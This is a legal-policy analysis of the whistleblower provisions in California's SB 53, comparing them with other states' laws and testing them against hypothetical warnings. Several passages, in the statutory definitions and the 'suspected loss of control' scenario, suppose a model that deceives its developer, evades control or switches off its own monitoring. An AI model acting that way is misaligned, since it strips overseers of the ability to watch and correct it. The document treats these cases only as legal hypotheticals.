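On the second request, the working group knew that readers wanted more about existing law. Its summary of the feedback mentions comments on whistleblower protections, "including their relationship to existing protections". Bommasani and colleagues say the working group disagreed with many of the critiques it received, but they do not explain why they left out section 1102.5, which they could have added with the one sentence Bullock and Arnold had supplied.

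The third request was about what happens after an employee speaks up. Bullock and Arnold suggested that handling the information properly might be even more important than preventing retaliation. They expected that, without preparation, the state would have no clear chain of command for processing a disclosure, sharing it securely and acting on it. A designated hotline or office would reassure companies that their secrets were safe and employees that the risk they took would have some result.

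California's Attorney General already had a general whistleblower line, but it was not an office prepared to judge whether a model's test results are alarming. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's paraphrase, one insider at a US AI company said they would not try to contact a regulator without knowing the right person or agency. One anonymous answer is weak evidence, but it illustrates the problem that a designated office would address.

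The Governor of California (2025) announced that the final report incorporated public feedback. The only item on whistleblowers in the report's list of substantive changes is the addition of references to "whistleblower protections for non-employees", which probably means all or part of the passage on contractors. The working group therefore expanded its discussion of who might be protected, but only by raising a question that it left open.

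### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's criticisms

The AI Whistleblower Initiative praised the working group for treating the lack of whistleblower protection as a critical gap. It especially welcomed the idea of protecting reports that go beyond violations of law, because AI risks are hard to predict and write into law. It also credited the working group with requiring only good faith rather than definitive proof. That gave the working group too much credit, since it had said only that protections "may draw upon" good faith, and section 1102.5 does not require definitive proof either.

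The group then listed six shortcomings, measuring the report against what it considered international best practice:

- **Coverage:** the working group left protection for people other than employees in doubt.
- **Public disclosure:** it did not propose protecting people who go public about imminent harm or after other channels fail.
- **Burden of proof:** it did not suggest making retaliation easier to prove. In California, employees must first show that retaliation contributed to their dismissal or other punishment, which is difficult without access to the company's internal messages.
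- **Deadlines:** it did not propose time limits for acknowledging a report or telling the employee what has happened to it.
- **Training:** it did not recommend that companies teach staff about their rights and the available channels.
- **Penalties:** it did not criticise California's $10,000 maximum, which is small in an industry where, according to the group, employees frequently earn mid-to-high six-figure sums.

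Some of these criticisms are stronger than others. The group overstated its case on coverage when it wrote that the working group had called for protecting "few individuals". The working group had described protection for all employees as the norm. The burden of proof and penalties are matters of enforcement, which the working group had openly set aside, though it is fair to object to that choice.

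The points about public disclosure and deadlines are harder to rebut, because the working group did discuss reporting procedures. It could have said what an employee may do if the board or the government ignores a warning, or how long she should wait for a reply. The right to warn letter had already raised the first question.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative's recommendation on training relied partly on its own survey, in which insiders were "consistently unaware" of their rights and of how to report a concern internally. The finding is only suggestive, because the survey was still open and the group gave no figures or sample size. Ideally, the group said, a company would have to show that 90% of a random sample of its employees could correctly answer 80% of a set of non-trivial questions about their whistleblowing options and rights.

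## Choosing who is protected

The California report described protection for all employees as normal and left open whether to add contractors. SB 53 leaves contractors out. Only employees whose work concerns the most serious safety incidents get its main new right, which is to warn about a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Earlier versions of the bill covered far more people, but legislators narrowed it about a week before it passed.

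### The people a law could protect

The narrowest option is to protect only safety staff. According to the Institute for Law & AI, these employees are probably the best placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed. This option also limits how many people can bring a claim against the company. But it leaves other employees who learn of a danger unprotected, and a company can more easily guess who sent an anonymous report if only a few people were entitled to send one.

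Protecting every employee would add the engineers who train a model, the staff who secure it, and the lawyers and managers who discuss its release. The rule would be simple to apply, because people generally know whether they are on the payroll. Companies would probably face more reports from people who had misunderstood a test result, although requiring employees to have reasonable cause to believe what they report would exclude the weakest of these.

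Contractors and unpaid advisers often do safety work, including red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its failures). The San Francisco Public Press reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, though it gives no figures. Retaliation against contractors is harder to identify because a company can let a contract lapse instead of dismissing someone, and companies let contracts lapse for many ordinary reasons.

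Outside evaluators, such as auditing firms or nonprofits that test models, are the most independent of the developer. The developer cannot fire them, but it can bind them to secrecy by contract or choose a more accommodating evaluator next time. A law that protects evaluators has to regulate dealings between two organisations, and it allows people outside the company to pass its secrets to officials.

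### How the bill narrowed

The 27 March version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defined "employee" to include corporate officers, as well as contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who dealt with the risk of critical harm. Much of this definition came from SB 1047, including a reference to "covered models", a term the new bill never defined. The March text defined a contractor as a firm and its managing officer, along with certain managers whom the Labor Commissioner had found responsible for violations. Read literally, this might have excluded a freelance tester without a firm of her own.

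The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered on 16 July fixed this by covering independent contractors, freelancers, workers supplied by labour contractors, and board members, if they were involved with catastrophic risk. Ordinary employees and corporate officers were covered whatever their work. The July version also barred developers from using contracts or policies to stop outside safety evaluators from reporting a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself. However, that clause did not cover retaliation, so a developer could still have stopped working with an evaluator that reported a risk.

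The version of 5 September replaced "employee" with "covered employee". It removed the references to contractors, advisers, board members and officers, and the clause on outside evaluators. In its analysis for a hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of contractors among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", and noted that red-teamers and auditors would have no protection. The new right would also exclude many ordinary employees, but the committee left this restriction out of the list and included it only in its description of the bill's terms.

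SB 1047 and the earlier drafts of SB 53 used the phrase "assessing, managing, or addressing" to limit which contractors qualified. The September version used it to limit which employees did, and set a stricter test: a covered employee must be "responsible for" this work, whereas contractors only had to be "involved with" it.

The September version was broader in one respect. Amendments that Wiener accepted in July would have limited the whistleblower sections to developers with annual revenue above $100 million. The final sections apply to every frontier developer, so they protect a safety tester at a start-up that has trained a very large model but has little revenue.

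Legislators had little time to debate the changes. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the bill returned to the committee because legislators had "substantially amended" it on the Assembly floor. The chair allowed two witnesses on each side to speak for two minutes each. The Assembly passed the bill 57–7 the next day, and the Senate passed it 29–8 a day later.

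Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for narrowing the coverage. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in discussions about the amendments. He said that Wiener had talked with TechNet and that Anthropic had provided technical assistance. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his office would not say who had been involved in particular edits.

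### Who counts as a covered employee

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a foundation model's weights (the numerical values it learned in training) without authorisation, and this leads to death, injury, or damage to or loss of property.
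- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a foundation model, and this causes death or injury.
- A foundation model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

This list is in the Labor Code. SB 53 has a slightly different list in the Business and Professions Code, which determines the incidents that companies must report to the state. That list includes the theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury. The Labor Code list also includes theft that leads to loss of property, which strengthens the case for treating security staff as covered employees.

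The law uses the four types of incident to define which employees are covered, not what they may report. The San Francisco Public Press confuses the two when it writes that the law protects reports of only four types of incident, three of which require death or injury to have already occurred. Luskin, who lists only the first three types, similarly objects that harm should not have to occur before a concern is worth reporting. But an employee responsible for preventing these incidents is covered even if none has ever happened, and she may report a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt.

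How many employees the definition covers depends on how "responsible" is interpreted. The broadest reading that the Institute for Law & AI considers could include a substantial share of a company's staff, including anyone with some responsibility for information security. The narrowest includes only members of the safety team who work specifically on catastrophic risks. The institute thinks that the definition probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but that a court may have to decide.

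SB 53 instructs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours the broad reading. But the bill's history supports the narrow one, because legislators deliberately replaced "employee" with a narrower term, and a reading that restored protection for almost everyone would undo that change.

The employee bears most of the uncertainty. The "reasonable cause to believe" standard applies to what her information shows about the company, and nothing in the text extends it to her belief that she is a covered employee. If she reports a danger that breaks no law and a court later decides that her job did not qualify, she may not be protected, even if her mistake about her status was honest and reasonable.

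Employers must notify covered employees of their rights. They can do this by giving each covered employee a written notice every year, which the employee must acknowledge. This notice would be useful evidence that the company considered that employee covered. But employers may instead post a notice in the workplace, which leaves employees to work out whether it applies to them.

### What everyone else may report

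SB 53 has two tiers of protection. Any employee may report a violation of law under section 1102.5, and SB 53 expressly preserves the right of non-covered employees to report violations of SB 53. Only covered employees have statutory protection for reporting a catastrophic danger when no law has been broken.

The tier open to all employees is more useful than it was before SB 53, because the law created new duties that a company can violate. For example, an accountant at a frontier developer could report that the company had failed to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or had made a materially misleading public statement about catastrophic risk. At a large frontier developer, she could also report that the company had breached its published framework.

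The remaining gap concerns companies that follow the rules but still create a serious danger. This could easily happen because each large developer writes its own framework and may set a weak standard or fail to anticipate a risk.

An employee outside the definition therefore needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a legal violation before she reports a danger. Judging this may require a lawyer's knowledge of the framework and the statute. Luskin points out that California courts also allow claims over dismissals that violate public policy. Such a claim might help this employee, but without a statute written for her situation, she would have to persuade a court that her dismissal qualified.

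### Four people with the same evidence

Suppose a large frontier developer is about to release a model that gives novices expert-level help in making a deadly pathogen. The company's framework allows the release and the company has made no misleading statements, so it has broken no law. Four people see the same test results, reasonably conclude that many people could die, and write to the Attorney General. The table shows whether the whistleblower statutes would protect each of them from retaliation by the developer.

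| Person | Narrow reading | Broad reading | If the release also violated SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator who tests for biological risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security engineer who guards model weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Product manager who helps decide on the release | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Contract red-teamer | No | No, unless a court treats her as an employee | No, with the same exception |

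The safety evaluator is the clearest case, since her job is to assess whether a catastrophic risk could materialise. A colleague who tests the model for unfair hiring recommendations might also belong to the safety team, but he would have a weaker claim because unfair hiring is not a critical safety incident. The definition lists assessing a risk separately from managing it, so the company would have a weak argument that a junior evaluator is not "responsible" for anything because she only runs tests and her managers decide what to do.

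The **security engineer** would qualify through the first kind of incident, because stolen weights could lead to loss of property and her job is to prevent the theft. If she qualifies, her protection covers reports of any specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a catastrophic risk, not only security problems. She could therefore report the pathogen results that a colleague showed her.

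The product manager may know more about the decision than the engineer because she sat in the meeting where managers discussed the results. Whether she qualifies depends on her duties. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company reviews risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model. She can argue that she is responsible for managing the risk if that process gives her a formal role, but probably not if she only sets launch dates and prices. Because the definition depends on a person's role, it can exclude a manager who watched her colleagues dismiss a danger while protecting an engineer who heard about it second-hand.

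The **contract red-teamer** may have produced the results herself, but the new right protects only employees. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that she is an employee. A red-teamer hired for three weeks would find that argument much harder to make. If a testing firm employs her, section 1102.5 may prohibit that firm from punishing her for reporting a violation, but it doesn't require the developer to keep using the firm.

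### Which companies meet the thresholds

The evaluator's protection also depends on whether her employer is a frontier developer, and no official list exists. Around the time Newsom signed the bill, the San Francisco Public Press named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI as covered, but it did not explain how it knew that each had used enough computing power. The Institute for Law & AI's January 2026 count included only OpenAI and xAI.

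The two counts differ partly because the institute included only publicly known frontier developers, so its figure is better seen as a minimum. Anthropic expected the bill to cover it, and companies have kept training larger models since January. OpenAI and xAI are the most clearly covered, Anthropic very likely is, and Google and Meta probably are, though on thinner evidence.

Even a new employee may not know whether the law applies to her employer. The legislature anticipated part of this problem and required the Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the definitions, to consider whether people outside a company can verify that the company meets them.

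### The dispute over the narrowing

Sunny Gandhi, vice president of political affairs at Encode, a sponsor of the bill, defended the narrower coverage. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had these protections, many more might "take advantage of this in an unfair way". He also said the sponsors took seriously the companies' wish to protect trade secrets and avoid being "dragged in public or in private" by whistleblowers.

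Business groups wanted further changes to the bill. In their September letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and its two co-signatories opposed "a special, one-off standard for a single sector", which they thought would cause confusion across industries. By then the bill no longer covered contractors, and the groups' remaining complaints about the whistleblower sections were mostly about what employees could report. In July, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress had warned that the definition of catastrophic risk left room for "subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators", as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded. Restricting the right to specialists partly addresses that concern.

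Two groups that had supported early drafts objected to the change. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, told the San Francisco Public Press that the narrower scope threatened accountability in an industry with little regulation. She argued that broad coverage protects the public as well as the whistleblower. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which campaigns for transparency, had wanted "fairly broad and fairly standard" protections. She complained that the final ones covered "only certain people that work in certain parts of an AI company".

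Gandhi's argument about trade secrets is not a very strong reason to exclude employees. The new right covers reports to officials and within the company, not to the press, and SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. Every employee can already take evidence of a legal violation to a government agency. Letting more employees report catastrophic dangers through similar channels would probably add little to the risk of a leak.

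The concern about unfair use is more plausible. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could report a danger to make the dismissal look like retaliation. But she could already do this by reporting a supposed violation of law, and Gandhi gave no examples or figures to show how often it happens. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect contractors as well as all employees, which suggests that broad coverage is workable. The comparison is limited because those industries have detailed safety rules that help courts decide whether a report was reasonable.

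The exclusion of contractors is the hardest part to justify. If an employee and a contractor run the same tests on the same model, only the employee is protected when warning the Attorney General. Legislators could have kept the July condition, which covered contractors only if they worked on catastrophic risk and so already excluded most of those the companies might worry about. A developer can also reduce the number of protected people by outsourcing its safety testing, whether or not it intends to.

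The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect independent contractors and former employees as well as current employees, according to Luskin. SB 53's definition does not mention former employees.

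## Choosing which warnings are protected when no law is broken

Under SB 53, a covered employee may warn officials about a danger that breaks no law, but only if the danger results from a "catastrophic risk". Legislators defined that term by the number of people hurt, the cost of the damage and what the model does to cause it. New York's broader test protects warnings about any "substantial and specific danger" to the public. A phrase in the California report suggested another approach, based on whether a company has broken its own safety policy.

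### Breach of company policy

Bommasani and colleagues probably meant actions that "violate company policies" as an example, not a legal test. If legislators made that phrase a condition, the law would protect an employee only when her employer had broken its own rules.

Such a condition would be easy to check. If a policy requires a biological test before every release, an engineer can find out whether anyone ran it, and neither she nor a judge has to estimate how many people the model might kill.

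Bullock and Arnold warned the working group that a company writes its own policy and would have a reason to keep it weak if protection depended on it. Its lawyers might replace "we will test every model before release" with "we aim to test models where appropriate". A policy test would also protect trivial reports, such as one about a safety form filed two days late. Bullock and Arnold added that existing laws covering warnings about lawful dangers base protection instead on how serious and how likely the danger is.

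### Substantial and specific danger

The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". *Whistleblower Protections for Federal Employees* (2010), a report by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which rules on such cases, lists this danger alongside violations of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds and abuse of authority. A federal employee who reports such a danger therefore does not have to identify a broken rule.

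The word "specific" excludes many weak complaints. According to *Initial Decision* (2022), a ruling in a federal whistleblower case, a disclosure must be detailed, not a vague allegation of wrongdoing. The ruling gives the example of a warning that a nuclear reactor's cooling system is inadequate, which would be protected. By analogy, a report that a model gave working instructions for a nerve agent in 14 of 20 tests would probably be specific enough, but a complaint that the company is moving too fast would not. The federal statute, as published by Justia, also excludes complaints about lawful policy decisions, unless the employee reasonably believes that the complaint reveals one of the listed wrongs or dangers.

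New York once had a stricter rule than California. Under the earlier version of section 740 of its Labor Law, an employee had to prove an actual violation of law that also created a substantial and specific danger (*Quirk v. Emergency Housing Group*, New York Appellate Division, 2003). The current version, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects an employee who reasonably believes that her employer's conduct either breaks the law or poses such a danger. It applies to all industries and covers former employees and many independent contractors. New York's governor signed a separate frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the state will rely on section 740 to protect AI whistleblowers.

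Illinois has both a broad test and a narrow one. Its general whistleblower law, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Retaliation for certain disclosures prohibited*, covers warnings about danger to employees or the public. In July 2026 the state enacted a frontier AI law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary. The whistleblower section of the new law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses SB 53's catastrophic-risk test almost word for word but leaves the general law in force. An Illinois employee who warns about a smaller danger can therefore rely on the general law. California's general law, section 1102.5, requires a violation, so the same narrow test leaves a much larger gap there.

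Colorado considered an even looser standard. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 25-1212* (2025) would have protected workers who reported a "substantial risk to public safety or security", without requiring that the risk be specific. It would have applied to developers that had trained a foundation model with at least $100 million of computing power. A House committee approved an amended version 7 to 3 in March 2025, but the General Assembly's bill page, *Public Safety Protections Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists the bill as lost.

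The Colorado governor's administration had opposed the bill. In Law Week Colorado's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Protect Whistleblowers at Large Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the official Michael McReynolds objected that the definition of a foundation model could include many applications with "no conceivable threat to public safety". This was a weak argument against the whistleblower right, because a worker who warned about a harmless application would not have met the substantial-risk test.

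The table compares the wording of these tests and the belief each one requires.

| Law | Lawful danger that an employee may report | Belief required |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Whistleblower Protection Act | "Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" | Reasonable belief |
| New York, section 740 | The same, with "the public health or safety" | Reasonable belief |
| Illinois, general law | "Substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety" | Good faith belief |
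| Colorado, HB25-1212 (not enacted) | "Substantial risk to public safety or security" | Reasonable cause to believe |
| California, SB 53 | "Specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", if it results from a catastrophic risk | Reasonable cause to believe |

Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that SB 53 was the first law he knew of to protect reports of a safety practice that "may not violate the law". The federal, New York and Illinois laws already protected such reports, and according to the same article, California's whistleblower law for health care did too. SB 53 was new mainly because it extended this protection to employees of AI companies in California.

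### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Under the enacted text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a risk is catastrophic only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- A frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a foundation model would materially contribute to the harm.
- The harm would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property damage and losses above $1 billion.
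- The harm would arise from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model would do one of three things: give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

An employee of a frontier developer can also warn about a foundation model too small to be a frontier model, even one trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

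SB 53 sets a threshold of 50 people for the potential harm but no minimum probability. A 2% chance that a model will help someone kill 5,000 people could be a material risk, but a near-certainty that it will help someone kill 40 is not a catastrophic risk unless the property damage is very large.

The $1 billion threshold is less useful to whistleblowers than it looks, because an employee who reports a purely financial catastrophic risk must also show a danger to "public health or safety". Suppose a model acting alone could steal $3 billion from banks without physically endangering anyone. This fits the definition of catastrophic risk, but a court could still decide that the employee had not reported a danger to public health or safety.

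SB 53 also excludes some risks, including those from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion would cover a model that repeats a page from a chemistry textbook, but probably not one that corrects the mistakes in a novice's failed experiment, because a textbook cannot do that. An employee may have to find out what is already public before she can judge whether her warning qualifies.

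Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government. The San Francisco Public Press concludes that employees are not protected if they raise concerns about an out-of-control system that accidentally kills people while a federal agency is using it. That may be right, but an employee could argue that the danger comes from a defect the developer created, and the text is unclear on this point. The remaining exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

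A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage, so a scandal that cuts a developer's market value by $1 billion does not qualify as a catastrophe for that reason alone. The San Francisco Public Press mistakenly describes this rule as limiting what a whistleblower could sue to recover.

The California Legislature's draft of 27 March 2025 had a higher casualty threshold, requiring a "critical risk" to threaten more than 100 people or over $1 billion in damage. But the draft did not require the harm to come from a single incident, and it included any cyberattack, even one that a human directed. It also covered many more crimes by a model acting with "limited human intervention". Lowering the threshold to 50 helped whistleblowers, but the new conditions probably took away more protection than this added, because a model that could help someone kill 60 people could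 often help someone kill more than 100.

Connecticut adopted a version of SB 53's test that took effect in October 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) likens the state's whistleblower protections to California's, but the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) leaves out evading control as a cause of catastrophic risk. For the warning to be protected, a Connecticut employee who thinks a model is escaping its developer's control would have to link the problem to a weapon or to an autonomous cyberattack or serious crime.

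### Reasonable cause and good faith

A good faith standard requires only that an employee sincerely believes what she reports, while a "reasonable cause to believe" standard also requires that the facts support her belief.

*Initial Decision* explains that the test in federal cases is whether a "disinterested observer" could reasonably reach the employee's conclusion. That observer knows the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily have found out. Suppose an engineer sees that a model scored 90% on a biology test and sincerely concludes that it can guide a novice through making a pathogen. She does not open the attached notes, which show that the questions came from a first-year textbook. She has acted in good faith, but an observer who had read the notes would not share her conclusion. The federal test does not bind a California court applying SB 53, though a judge would probably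 consider similar facts.

SB 53 uses both standards. In FindLaw's copy of section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, the ban on retaliation requires employees to have reasonable cause to believe what they report. The anonymous reporting process that large frontier developers must provide is open to covered employees who believe in good faith that there is a danger or a violation. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee could therefore use the process properly and still not be protected from retaliation. If the company worked out that the engineer who misread the biology test had used it, and fired her, she would have no retaliation claim under that section. Legislators had good reason to let staff raise half-formed worries internally, where a colleague can easily correct a misreading, but less reason to let the company punish them for it.

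Illinois changed the standard in its general whistleblower law from reasonable cause to good faith. The National Law Review described the new standard as friendlier to whistleblowers but noted that Illinois courts had not yet defined it. A court could still treat a wildly unreasonable belief as evidence that the employee did not really hold it. The state's frontier AI law uses reasonable cause for warnings about catastrophic risk, while a related amendment to the general law protects good-faith reports that a company has violated the AI law.

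Employers can contest reasonableness before a trial. In *Cueto v. Jura Pentium Inc* (2025), a New York case, the company argued that an employee had no claim because she could not show she reasonably believed it had broken a law. An AI company employee may face a similar argument over a prediction, which is harder to support than a claim about what the company has already done.

The reasonable-belief standard may make SB 53's thresholds less strict, because its wording matches section 1102.5, which protects reasonable mistakes about the law. If courts read SB 53 the same way, an employee who reasonably but wrongly thought a danger met the definition of catastrophic risk could still be protected.

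### When breaking a policy breaks the law

SB 53 makes some policy breaches illegal by requiring large frontier developers to comply with their own frameworks, although it does not include a policy-breach test. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports such a breach to a government agency, without requiring the employee to estimate how many people could die.

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, its measures against catastrophic risks, its security for unreleased model weights and its internal use of its models. Breaching another company policy, such as one on how a chatbot responds to users in distress, doesn't automatically violate SB 53.

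This arrangement partly restores the incentive that Bullock and Arnold warned about, because a framework that promises "appropriate testing" is much harder to breach than one that names a test and a passing score. SB 53 limits the incentive by requiring every large frontier developer to have a framework, so a company cannot avoid reports by having no policy. The company must also publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days.

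The 30 days start when the company makes the change. A developer could remove a test from its framework on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish its reasons a few weeks later. An employee could not report the missing test as a breach, but she could report the company if it never published the change. A covered employee could still warn about a catastrophic danger, because that right does not depend on the framework. Protection for employees who are not covered depends much more on how the company has worded its promises.

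SB 53 bars smaller frontier developers, as well as large ones, from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The law sets civil penalties only for large frontier developers, but a false statement by a smaller one is still a violation that any employee may report.

### Five warnings compared

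The table applies the tests to five warnings and splits the first between a large and a smaller frontier developer. In each case, a covered employee has good evidence and writes to the Attorney General before anyone is hurt. The last column shows whether any employee could report the matter as a violation of SB 53.

| Warning | Breach of company policy | Substantial and specific danger | Danger from a catastrophic risk | Violation of SB 53 |
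|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped framework test, large developer | Yes | Only with other evidence of danger | Only with other evidence of danger | Yes |
| Same skipped test, smaller developer | Yes | Only with other evidence of danger | Only with other evidence of danger | Only if the company misled the public |
| Weapons risk to 40 people | Depends on the policy | Yes | No | Not by itself |
| $2 billion cyberattack directed by a human | Depends on the policy | Only if it threatens health or safety | Probably not | Not by itself |
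| 200 deaths over separate incidents | Depends on the policy | Yes | Probably not | Not by itself |
| Suspected loss of control | Depends on the policy | Probably | If it could harm more than 50 people | If the company fails to report a qualifying incident |

Suppose managers skip a promised test for biological risks to meet a launch date. Nobody knows what the test would have found, so skipping it does not show that the model is dangerous. An employee would need other evidence, such as alarming results from an earlier version, to meet either danger test. At a large frontier developer, she or any of her colleagues can instead report the breach of the framework.

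At a smaller developer, skipping the same test breaks only the company's own policy. If the release announcement describes the test as complete, an employee can report a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. If the company says nothing about the test, she could argue that its published policy was misleading. But the company has a good defence if it meant to follow the policy when it published it, so without other evidence of danger she may have no protection.

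In the second case, a model gives expert-level help in making a chemical weapon that could kill everyone in a small building, which holds at most 40 people. New York's test would protect the warning because the danger is serious and specific, but SB 53's danger test would not, because it requires a material risk of more than 50 casualties. If 40 were only the employee's best estimate and casualties could plausibly range from 10 to 80, she could reasonably see a material risk of more than 50, so a less precise estimate could give her a stronger claim.

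The third case is a model that could help a criminal shut down a payment network and cause $2 billion in damage. The criminal would choose the targets and approve each step. SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, so this danger does not qualify, though the March draft would have covered it. It is hard to see why a whistleblower law should exclude cyberattacks directed by a human, because SB 53 covers a model that helps a human build a weapon even if the human makes every decision.

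The Institute for Law & AI writes that SB 53 does not cover any cyberattack that a human directs. This reading may be too broad, because a criminal could give a model one instruction and leave it to plan and carry out the attack. The criminal would have directed the attack but arguably not supervised it. Even if SB 53 covered such an attack, the employee would have to connect the damage to public health or safety, which would be easier if the target were a hospital network. The federal and New York tests also refer to health or safety, so they might not protect a warning about a purely financial loss either.

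In the fourth case, a model helps 25 unconnected people make small chemical weapons, each of which could kill eight people. The attacks could kill 200 people in total, but no single attack would kill more than 50. The employee could argue that the release of the model is the single incident. However, the definition refers to an incident in which the model provides the assistance, and here it does so 25 times. The Institute for Law & AI criticises the single-incident rule for excluding dangers of this kind. The rule suits a law about sudden catastrophes, but it makes little sense to people whom the model puts at risk through many small attacks.

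The **suspected loss of control** is harder to judge. An employee finds signs in the logs that a model used inside the company has switched off part of the software that monitors it. Evading the developer's control is one of the listed causes, and she does not have to be certain that it happened. Her belief may still be reasonable even if the cause turns out to be a software fault. But she also has to explain how this could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, which is more difficult. Her case would be stronger if the model could also run laboratory equipment or control a power grid than if it only sorted documents.

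The logs may also support a report of a violation. If a frontier model deceived its developer to get around monitoring during ordinary use, and this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, the company must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the company misses that deadline, any employee could report the failure, but until then an employee who is not covered might have no violation to report.

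### Whether harm must already have occurred

The San Francisco Public Press lists SB 53 in a table as offering no protection before harm occurs, which again confuses critical safety incidents with reportable dangers. A covered employee need only report that a company's activities "pose" a danger. When the outlet asked Wiener whether employees were protected when they reported concerns before harm occurred, he answered, "I think it would be before or after."

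The criticism is partly right about employees who are not covered. They can report a company for hiding a critical safety incident, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that such incidents usually involve harm that has already happened. If someone steals a frontier model's weights and nobody has been hurt, the company may not have to report the theft as an incident. In that case, an employee who is not covered cannot report the company's silence as a violation, though she could still report a breach of the framework's security rules or a misleading public statement, neither of which requires harm.

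### Chilled warnings and vague warnings

An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that there is a material risk, but that includes some basis for thinking that more than 50 people could be hurt. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show that a safety risk would cause enough damage, which exaggerates the burden.

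In a more careful version of the argument, the Institute for Law & AI expects the catastrophic-risk requirement to discourage reporting because the harm from a new AI system is so hard to calculate. This seems likely, since an employee has to estimate casualties, decide whether they would come from one incident and consider how much human oversight counts as meaningful before risking her job. A careful lawyer might advise her to wait for more evidence, and the company may release the model in the meantime.

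The business groups' best argument against protecting reports of lawful conduct was the opposite concern, that a loose standard would let employees present ordinary disagreements as dangers. SB 53's thresholds reduce the number of possible reports but do not make the rule much clearer. The law does not define "material", "meaningful" or "single incident", and specialists who disagree about whether a model is dangerous will probably also disagree about whether it could kill 30 people or 300.

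Other rules deal with vague warnings more directly. Federal employees must give specific details, and they generally have no protection for complaints about lawful policy choices. In New York, a court may order an employee to pay the employer's legal costs if the claim had no basis in law or fact. This rule could also discourage some genuine whistleblowers, but it does not exclude a well-supported warning just because only 40 people are in danger.

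One can reasonably argue for keeping SB 53 narrow. The law addresses catastrophes, and legislators may not have wanted to give AI employees a right to report ordinary hazards that most other California employees lack. New York avoids that inequality by protecting employees in every industry, but a similar change to section 1102.5 would affect every employer in California and probably meet much wider opposition.

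A smaller amendment could remove the words "resulting from a catastrophic risk" from section 1107.1. A covered employee would still need reasonable cause to believe that the company posed a specific and substantial danger to the public, but she could report the chemical weapon that threatens 40 people, or the one that could kill eight at a time, without having to predict a catastrophe.

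## Choosing who may receive a warning and what they must do with it

SB 53 protects a covered employee who warns certain people inside the company, the Attorney General or a "federal authority". The list excludes reporters and the state office that collects incident reports from the companies. An employee who warns someone not on the list can lose her protection, even if she is right about a catastrophic risk.

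Suppose a safety evaluator at a large frontier developer runs tests showing that a model can help novices make a deadly pathogen. The company plans to release the model in three weeks, and the release would break no law.

### Inside the company

The evaluator can tell her manager or anyone else with authority over her. She can also tell a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but only if that colleague is also a covered employee. Section 1102.5 doesn't require this for reports of illegal conduct. She may have no protection if she confides in a compliance lawyer whose job doesn't involve critical safety incidents, even though a compliance lawyer is an obvious person to ask. The Institute for Law & AI sees an advantage in steering employees towards safety specialists, who can best judge the risk.

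A large frontier developer must offer a "reasonable internal process" for employees to report anonymously, but smaller frontier developers need not. Under section 1107.1, as reproduced by FindLaw, the company must send the employee who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors. The wording suggests that directors should see the reports themselves and not just a manager's summary.

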